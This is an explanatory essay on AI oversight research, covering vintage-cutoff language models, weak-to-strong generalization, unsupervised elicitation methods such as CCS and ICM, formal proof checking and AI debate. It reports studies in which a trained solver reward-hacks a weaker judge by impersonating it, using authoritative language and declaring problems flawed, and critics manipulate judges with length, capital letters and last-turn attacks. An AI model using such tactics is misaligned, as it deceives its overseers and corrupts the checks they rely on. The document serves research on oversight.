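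Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Its developers traced both leaks to journals that had started before 1913, because the catalog gave every volume of a journal the date of the first. The same mistake could ruin a test of whether a model can derive general relativity, since a scientific journal founded in 1850 might well discuss Einstein in its 1920 volume.

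Post-training can bring in later knowledge too. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had one modern Claude model judge its replies and another hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles. Hla's model learned to follow instructions from replies that a modern model had written freely. Each judgment from a modern model carries little information, but ten thousand judgments about physics could carry more than enough to steer a model toward relativity. Judging whether talkie follows instructions is much less likely to bring in later knowledge.

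TypewriterLM's developers controlled its training replies more closely, building them from words in a pre-1913 source passage plus a short list of function words. But modern models still wrote some of the matching questions and helped choose which examples to keep.

### Small models and poor scans

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every old text has to come from a scan. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse for these tests.

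The models are also weak by current standards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared several of them on multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge, a set of harder grade-school science questions:

| Model | Weights | Text up to | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 36.1% |
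| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Most of these questions have four options, so GPT-1900 was guessing on the science questions. If such a model fails to explain the photoelectric effect, that failure doesn't show whether the text of its time implied the explanation.

Part of the gap comes from language. When the researchers rewrote some HellaSwag questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, Qwen3-4B's score fell to 54.0%, almost the same as talkie's 52.3%.

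Language matters in a more basic way for relativity, because all three vintage models in the table were trained almost entirely on English text. Einstein published his work on gravity in German and learned the geometry he needed from the work of German and Italian mathematicians.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would start with several models that differ only in their training cutoff, say 1900, 1906, 1911 and 1925. The 1925 model would have been trained on texts about general relativity, so if it could not explain the theory or calculate with it, the older models' failures would be uninformative. Hla has taken a small step toward such a test with *GPT-1905*, which is the same size as his first model but trained on about 40 billion tokens, including Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons.

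The questions should come in stages, each giving away a little more:

1. an open question, such as what is wrong with current theories of gravity;
2. the same question with the relevant observations;
3. the assumption that fails;
4. several finished theories, including wrong ones that people of the time believed, with the task of picking the right one.

If a model needs the third stage to succeed, the experimenter has supplied much of the discovery. Recording how much computation and how many labels each success took would distinguish answers the texts only imply from answers the model can compute.

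Grading should not depend on a modern judge who knows what to look for. The bending of starlight offers a number that a computer can check. For light that just grazes the Sun, with mass M and radius R, a Newtonian calculation and general relativity give

Newtonian angle = 2GM ÷ (c²R) ≈ 0.87 arcseconds

relativistic angle = 4GM ÷ (c²R) ≈ 1.75 arcseconds

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Einstein was still using the smaller formula in 1911, so a model that repeated its library would give about 0.87. One that had worked out the effect of curved space would give 1.75. Mercury's 43 arcseconds would be a poorer check, because the figure is in the library and a model could adjust a wrong theory to fit it. The starlight figure also has a weakness, which is that newspapers all over the world reported it after the 1919 eclipse. The experimenters would have to search the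 training text for any trace of it.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests tests in invented worlds with hidden laws, where no later text can leak in because none exists. These tests could show whether a system can discover laws, but not whether human text already implies an answer, since nobody has written about these worlds.

The talkie team planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September its page still listed the model as forthcoming. The team thinks it can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. The original ChatGPT was trained on many explanations of general relativity and still often made mistakes in long calculations, so a model of the same ability trained only on old text would probably not derive the theory.

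Smaller targets may suit such models better. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that talkie beat all the other models when scored on the probability it gave to each answer, but was weak when it had to write answers itself. Researchers could therefore borrow the method of BrainBench, a neuroscience test, and check whether talkie gives a higher probability to the real results of a few thousand papers from 1931 to 1935 than to altered versions. This test would cover thousands of results instead of one famous theory, and nobody would have to ask the model the right question.

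## Drawing answers out with weak labels or none

If tests on old texts eventually showed that pretrained models often represent discoveries before anyone makes them, a supervisor could oversee a superhuman model without being able to do its work. To check the million-line program, she would choose a question, such as whether a given function leaks passwords, and give the model just enough information to identify what she is asking. Developers could use its answers to block unsafe code or to reward the next assistant during training. People would still have to choose the questions and, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, check that the model interprets them as intended.

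Methods for doing this differ in what people supply and in what they assume about the model:

| Method | What people supply | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | Flawed labels for the task itself | The truth is easier for the model to learn than the supervisor's errors |
| Adding a confidence loss | Flawed labels, and a rough idea of how many answers are "true" | The model's own leanings are better than the labels |
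| Easy-to-hard generalization | Correct labels for an easier task | The model uses the same concept for easy and hard cases |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Only the questions | The intended concept is more salient to the model than any other that fits |

The confidence loss rounds the student's predictions to true or false, so it requires an estimate of what share of answers are true. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that half of each batch was rounded to true, which suited their balanced datasets. If only one function in a hundred leaked passwords, the same rule would train the student to flag half of all functions. For such cases, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share from the weak supervisor's predictions, but those predictions may be wrong.

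They also tested easy-to-hard generalization in chess. Models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language datasets, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

### A skill that nobody had labeled

Burns and colleagues' image experiment tested whether weak labels can draw out a skill that pretraining never demonstrated. The strong students were pretrained with DINO, which uses pictures without captions or categories and, roughly, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labeled pictures from ImageNet, which people have sorted into a thousand categories.

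The team left DINO's weights fixed and trained a linear readout on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures, then tested it on 10,000 others. They did this with two DINO networks:

| DINO network | AlexNet | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor, and their pretraining included no category labels, so they cannot have been recalling labels. The better student fell further short of its ceiling, by 10.7 points against 3.0 for the other. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but if this pattern held, weak labels would draw out the smallest share of the most capable students' abilities.

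The experiment only partly answers the worry about pretraining leakage. DINO's developers pretrained it on ImageNet's own pictures, which people had chosen to fit a list of categories, so a network that learns to group similar pictures will find many of those categories. The experiment is evidence that weak labels can elicit a skill nobody demonstrated to the model. People are already good at naming what is in a picture, though, so it isn't evidence that weak labels can elicit a skill no human has. A linear readout on fixed activations can also recover only answers that those activations already represent, and the experiment tested nothing like a proof that takes 84 hours to find.

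### What the proofs assume

Several groups have proved that weak labels can work under certain conditions. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) treat a strong model as a mixture of concepts, each with a starting weight. One example of a concept is talking like a pirate. They told Falcon, a small model, to answer questions as a pirate. It got the style right but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on such replies taught it the style but made its answers worse. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in pirate talk and gave no rhymes.

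In a simplified setting, fine-tuning a strong model on systematically wrong labels provably cannot remove the errors. Keeping the strong model close to its original behavior doesn't solve the problem, because this only mixes the weak model's errors with the strong model's own starting bias. One proposed fix is to put a few weak examples in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the training questions itself, and then fine-tune it on those answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 prompted this way answered as a pirate and named Paul Newman.

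Suppose the strong model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the user wants replies from a pirate, and each pirate reply in the prompt multiplies those odds by ten. After three replies the odds are about even, and after six they are about a thousand to one. The replies' mistakes about films matter little, because the model uses the replies only to work out which concept they illustrate. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples are added, though more slowly when the weak model is worse. But a concept that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples are added, so the proof assumes that the strong model already has the target concept.

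They also argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student does better than the same strong model without weak supervision. By that standard, fine-tuning on weak labels often failed. On math word problems, it frequently made GPT-3.5 less accurate. Their own method improved GPT-3.5 but helped GPT-4o-mini only a little.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make a weaker assumption about what the student knows. They study small two-layer networks on a task where the right answer depends on how far the input lies along one direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining has found a smaller subspace that contains this direction but has not found the direction itself. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in that subspace and learns from the weak model's answers to them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the training time needed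 depends on the size of the subspace, not the size of the whole space.

In the simulation, the whole space had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. After 10,000 steps, the units that started out well placed had almost found the direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs from the whole space, had not found it after 20 million steps and had overwritten part of what the network had learned about a related task. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the ordinary method was not restricted to the right subspace. The proof covers only functions that are symmetric around zero, and it does not analyze the last layer, which turns directions into answers.

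Yao and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a strong model without pretraining fails even when it trains on correct labels. They also ran weak-to-strong experiments on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Early checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

All three proofs assume that pretraining has already found the concept, or the region that contains it. They can't establish whether it has done so for a particular question about drugs or code.

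### Searching for consistent answers

If a strong model already represents the answer, a supervisor might do better to leave out the flawed labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022, was an early way of doing this. Researchers turn each question into two prompts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each group to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. They then look for a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p(yes) and p(no) with the lowest loss:

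loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalizes uncertainty. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If a prompt mentions a professor's opinion, a probe that tracks whether the professor would agree can have as low a loss as one that tracks truth, because the professor also agrees with exactly one of the two versions. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2023, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The loss is also the same if a probe swaps true and false, so researchers usually score both readings against the correct answers and keep the better one. A supervisor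 without those answers would need at least a few questions she can answer herself.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the pretrained model. If D is a set of questions xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, its score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The model predicts each label with all the other labeled questions in its prompt, and P(D) adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives:

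P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled questions)

I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as labels that mark two different answers to one arithmetic problem as correct. α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- A: Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: Honesty is more harmless than lying.
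- C: Hacking unit tests (short programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities below are hypothetical, with α set to 1:

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 70% | 0 | −1.43 |
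| True, True, True, True | 95% | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, True, True, False | 20% | 0 | −6.44 |

The best labeling follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second row is just as consistent but reverses that meaning, which is a less likely use of the word. Labels that are all "true" are very easy to predict, so only the penalty for contradictions rules them out. The last row labels both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless, so its labels do not help the model predict one another.

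Trying every labeling of a thousand questions would be hopeless, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. Pick another question and have the model label it, with the labeled questions in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, look for the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

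The search can return to earlier questions and change their labels. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on the benchmarks' own labels:

| Task | Trained on the benchmark's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
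| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chat reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The second task consists of questions that many people get wrong. A model that labeled answers by popular belief would do badly on it, so ICM evidently found something better. But people who know the facts have corrected most of these misconceptions in print, so a model that predicted what a well-informed person would say could do just as well. The test cannot distinguish that kind of human simulator from a model reporting its own knowledge.

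Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If that understanding is wrong, though, ICM has no outside information to correct it.

ICM also worked at a larger scale. The team trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of chat replies without human labels, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. In a separate test of the reward models, most scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, but one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. In those cases, the human labels supplied information that ICM had not found in the model.

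### Telling who wrote a blog post

The blog task was meant to test a skill at which models are far better than people. Its posts come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a 2006 academic collection in which bloggers reported their own gender. Each question pairs a post by a man with one by a woman. Five native speakers hired through a freelancing site were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points, and a specialist in writing style might do better, but the gap is still large. A Llama model trained on labels from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, reached 77%, so this skill was not hard to draw out.

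The corpus is public, so Llama's pretraining data may include some of it. Wen and colleagues could not check because they did not have access to that data. Their general arguments against contamination concern the other tasks. Including the posts would matter little unless the data also showed who wrote them, for instance in a copy of the corpus or on the blogger's profile page.

The scores are indirect evidence that the model had not memorized most of the labels, since fine-tuning on correct ones would probably have brought them out and pushed accuracy well above 80.5%. But partial memorization could still account for some of the result. A model that remembered the answer for 20% of the pairs and got 75% of the others right from style alone would also score 80%. Testing the model on posts published after its training cutoff would show whether it did rely on memorization.

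Even if the model memorized nothing, the answer here is implied by many faint cues, combined, in how people write. The labels are also easy to collect because bloggers can report their gender, while a supervisor worried about superhuman code would have no comparable source of labels.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a test they expected ICM to fail. They had a Claude model write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and defined that one as the better poem. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

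The model certainly knew which poems mentioned the sun, since it only had to find a word, but it didn't know that the researchers wanted those poems. By the working test, the answer needs almost no computation and probably only a few labels, or a single sentence such as "I like poems about the sun". Unsupervised elicitation fails here because the model isn't given the question. If the researchers had asked which poem's author was born first, the model would have had a clear question but might not have known the answer.

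### Competing with a more salient concept

Sometimes the question is clear but another concept is more salient to the model. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test this and two other conditions that a real supervisor would probably face. They tested several simple methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, including CCS and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels the questions using its previous labels as examples. They also trained easy-to-hard probes on statements that one number is larger than another. They did not test fine-tuning, including weak-to-strong training.

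In one dataset, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school math problem. The researchers added a sentence such as "a professor said the answer is 50", choosing at random which solution the professor agreed with. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation points and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient to the model. This is a concern for supervisors, and it fits Burns and colleagues' warning about imitation saliency.

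Another dataset consisted of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method was mostly right. When the prompt asked whether the same statement was factually correct, almost all the methods still produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. A supervisor who could not check the facts would have received consistent labels for the wrong question. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

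Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the CCS loss with correct labels for the easy number statements, in the hope that the labels would exclude concepts unrelated to truth. The other used ensembles, which add up 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. They weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest or by its accuracy on the number statements. On the PolitiFact statements, the only methods that did not favor political leaning over accuracy were ensembles of probes built from the directions in which the activations varied most. But no version worked reliably on all the datasets.

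### Mostly harmless examples

Real data are often imbalanced. Most commands that people run on a computer are harmless, so a supervisor who collects examples at random may get few malicious ones, or none. She can't correct the imbalance without knowing which commands are malicious.

This matters especially for CCS, because it subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" prompts. If every math solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" prompt makes a true statement. The average then contains whatever the model uses to represent truth, and subtracting it removes what the probe was supposed to find. As expected, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. It should also fail when they are all incorrect, for the same reason, but in that case it did as well as with a balanced set, or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

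They then tested the methods on sequences of ten commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on statements comparing numbers scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight Llama model, which suggests that the larger model uses some general representation of truth. With the eight-billion-weight model, the same probe scored only 0.67, although CCS had scored 0.75 on a balanced set.

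The test may have been easier than a real one. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could pick up differences in style. At a score of 0.75, a malicious sequence would still rank above a safe one in a quarter of pairs.

### Questions with no answer

For the third condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the math solutions very high or very low scores and leave the opinions in the middle. The researchers measured this as

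relative confidence = ½ × Var(math scores) ÷ Var(all scores)

where Var is the variance and the two kinds of question count equally in the total. For example, if math scores are always +1 or −1 and opinions score +0.1 or −0.1, both equally often, relative confidence is about 0.99. If opinions also score +1 or −1, it is 0.5.

Some methods ranked the math solutions fairly well, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. Their scores were about as confident on opinions as on arithmetic. A probe trained with correct labels for the math and a target of 0.5 for the opinions did much better, so the activations contained information that could have separated the two. CCS separated them, but only by putting the two datasets at different ends of its scale, which suggests the mixture was rather artificial. Opinions also differ from factual questions the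 model can't answer. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to spot unanswerable questions by their low-confidence scores.

### Hidden answers and missing answers

A supervisor who gets poor answers from a model needs to know whether it has better ones, because further elicitation is a waste of time if it doesn't. This is hard to tell without correct answers to at least some of the questions.

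Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and trains a strong student on her labels. The student disagrees with her on 20% of the questions. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the student is right every time they disagree, its accuracy is 90%, and if it is wrong every time, its accuracy is 50%. If it disagrees at random, it corrects her on about 6 questions in 100 and replaces her right answer with a wrong one on about 14, for an accuracy of 62%. She sees the same rate of disagreement in all three cases.

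Confidence doesn't settle the matter, partly because some of these methods, including the confidence loss and CCS, train for it. The records leave a 30% chance that the pneumonia drug works, but a probe that gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7 has a CCS loss of 0.09, while one that gives them 0 and 1 has a loss of zero. CCS therefore favors a probe that hides the uncertainty. ICM hides it too, because it has to give every question one label or the other.

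Consistency is also weak evidence. If ICM ranked ten untested drugs by comparing them in pairs, it could check that no drug was both better and worse than another, but all 3,628,800 possible rankings pass that check. Mutual predictability would narrow the choice, though perhaps only to the ranking that best fits some familiar idea, such as that drugs resembling successful ones tend to succeed.

Agreement among several methods is not enough reason to trust their answers, because they may all have found the same wrong concept in the model. On the PolitiFact statements, nearly all the methods picked out political leaning when the question was about facts.

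Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained student model on weak labels can make the right answers easier to read off its activations without getting the student to give all of them. On some of their language datasets, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained student, while fine-tuning the student on correct labels reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably more than the student's own answers after the weak training. They could only discover this difference because they had the correct labels.

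A supervisor might have other ways to check a few answers, and the best ones to check are those on which she and the student disagree. If the student is right on 27 of 30 such questions, it probably knows something she doesn't. If it is right on 9, it is doing no better than chance. But the questions she can check are likely to be the easier ones, and the student may know the answers to those and only be guessing on the rest.

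## Checking answers that had to be worked out

A supervisor who can check every answer doesn't need to know whether the model was guessing. This matters most for answers the model has to work out. GPT-6 Astra needed 20 hours to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture, and its weights almost certainly held no finished proof that training on labels could have elicited beforehand. Once the proof was written in Lean, a computer could check it. How well people can oversee such work depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, which varies a great deal between tasks.

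### Why checking can be easier

It is easier to check that 37 times 43 is 1591 than to find those factors. Formal proof extends this advantage to mathematics in general. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Unless the kernel has a bug, it won't accept a false theorem, whether the model reasoned its way to the proof, got lucky or was trying to deceive its supervisor. The supervisor can therefore be much weaker than the model and doesn't have to trust it.

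Some claims are easy to check in only one direction. If a function leaks passwords, a model can prove it by supplying an input that triggers the leak, which the supervisor can run. No single run can show that the function never leaks, and a 20-character password has about 10^39 possible values, so testing them all is infeasible. A proof about the code can cover every input, but someone has to find it, and developers rarely write programs with a proof in mind.

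### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions. It leaves several other things open:

- Whether the statement says what people meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and formally requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof.
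- Whether the language's conventions match ordinary usage. Lean defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, and for whole numbers that can't be negative it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A careless translation of a hard theorem can turn out to be false, or easy to prove, because of a case that mathematicians would exclude.
- Whether the assumptions can all hold together. Any claim at all is provable about a graph with more lines than its points allow, since no such graph exists.
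- Whether the definitions match the world. A proof that a program keeps passwords secret usually doesn't cover an employee who emails the database to a friend.

A model rewarded for accepted proofs would also be rewarded for exploiting a badly written statement. Reading the statement is at least less work than reading the proof. The Erdős–Sós conjecture fits in one sentence, so a mathematician can compare it with the Lean version. But a complete description of what a million-line program should do might run to thousands of pages and contain mistakes.

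Tests have a similar weakness. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models argue about solutions to a coding benchmark and found that some of the benchmark's tests did not match the written tasks.

### Work with no cheap check

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute call tasks "crisp" if they have clear standards of success and "fuzzy" if they don't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their main example is estimating whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Developers can't safely test this by deploying the system in high-stakes situations, so they have to judge how strong the indirect evidence is overall, including honesty tests and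 experiments on weaker models.

Combining evidence is hard because the pieces can share a weakness. Suppose each of ten studies is evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If the 10% is instead the chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, the chance that all ten are misleading is still 10%. A reviewer could read each study carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

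People can also go wrong when a check is available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but never ran the check that could have revealed a hidden flaw. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they caught defects varied substantially.

### Debate and decomposition

Two older proposals try to create an easy check for answers that lack one. In decomposition, people split a hard task into pieces small enough to judge and then combine the results. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

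Chess shows why this could work. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from some position. Checking this directly could mean examining a huge number of games. Instead, that debater can play White against the other. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge only has to look at one finished game. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it would take.

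In real arguments, unlike in chess, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many subclaims, at least one of which must be wrong, but make them so hard that the honest debater can't find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. In a later protocol, one player assigns a probability to every subclaim and the other chooses which one to examine next, so that a player gains less by hiding the flaw.

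In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play this newer game. The players settled into strategies that exploited the weaker side or conveyed nothing useful, which Guan and Hou attribute to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the strategies that training produces. Their models had only about one billion weights, though, and may have been too weak to play the game well.

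### What weaker judges have gained

Experiments with current models have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

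Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where random guessing would have scored 50%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

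Elasky and colleagues looked for what makes the difference. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model rules on whether the solution is correct. They compared this with letting only the proposer argue. The gains are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions:

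| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

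The first gain shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, and then it mostly summarized what the critic had written. Where debate helped, a single critique did as well as a longer exchange.

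A person judging a superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful, because someone who can't follow an objection to a million-line program can only decide whether to believe it.

How much decomposition helps seems to depend on the task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points on fact-finding, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on a very difficult exam. It brought no gain on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the model split up the subject matter of a conversation, which doesn't help people decide whether a speaker is lying. The samples were small, drawn from a set of 191 questions,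 but deception is what a safety supervisor would most want to detect.

### Training against a weak judge

Most of these experiments used a judge only to rate finished answers. Developers also want to use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, where a model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes repeatedly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it whenever a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. They had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

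At first the model learned more mathematics, and its accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%. Then accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to impersonate the judge in comments it added to its solutions, to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation rate was about 90% by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

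This makes the earlier arithmetic about imperfect checkers look optimistic, since it used a checker that accepts a fixed 1% of wrong answers. Training raises that share, because each wrong answer that passes makes similar answers more likely. Selection can have the same effect without training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that, on ten programming questions, choosing the judge's favorite of up to 20 answers raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy.

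When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alongside the solver and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the judge alone peaked at 72.6%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate raised the peak by only two points. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training.

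The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then it used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the solution. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, saw something similar with smaller models. Some of their critics learned to agree with a solution and then denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

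Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the DeepMind researchers, suggest in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training counteracts this. After training, they use only the solver's first answer, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the solver improves.

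### Whether the author knows

Burns and colleagues claim that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions. This case falls between eliciting answers and checking them. The million-line program would be a computable answer, which the model has to work out. But once the model had written the program, its judgment of whether the program does what the user asked would be a represented answer. A supervisor could elicit that judgment with weak labels, without a proof or a debate.

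This requires the model to compare the program with the user's request while writing it, and to still have the result when someone asks. For a program written over many hours, the result might survive only in the model's notes. The judgment also has to be about the request itself. A model that tries variants until the tests pass has learned that the tests pass, which is different from learning whether the program does what the user asked.

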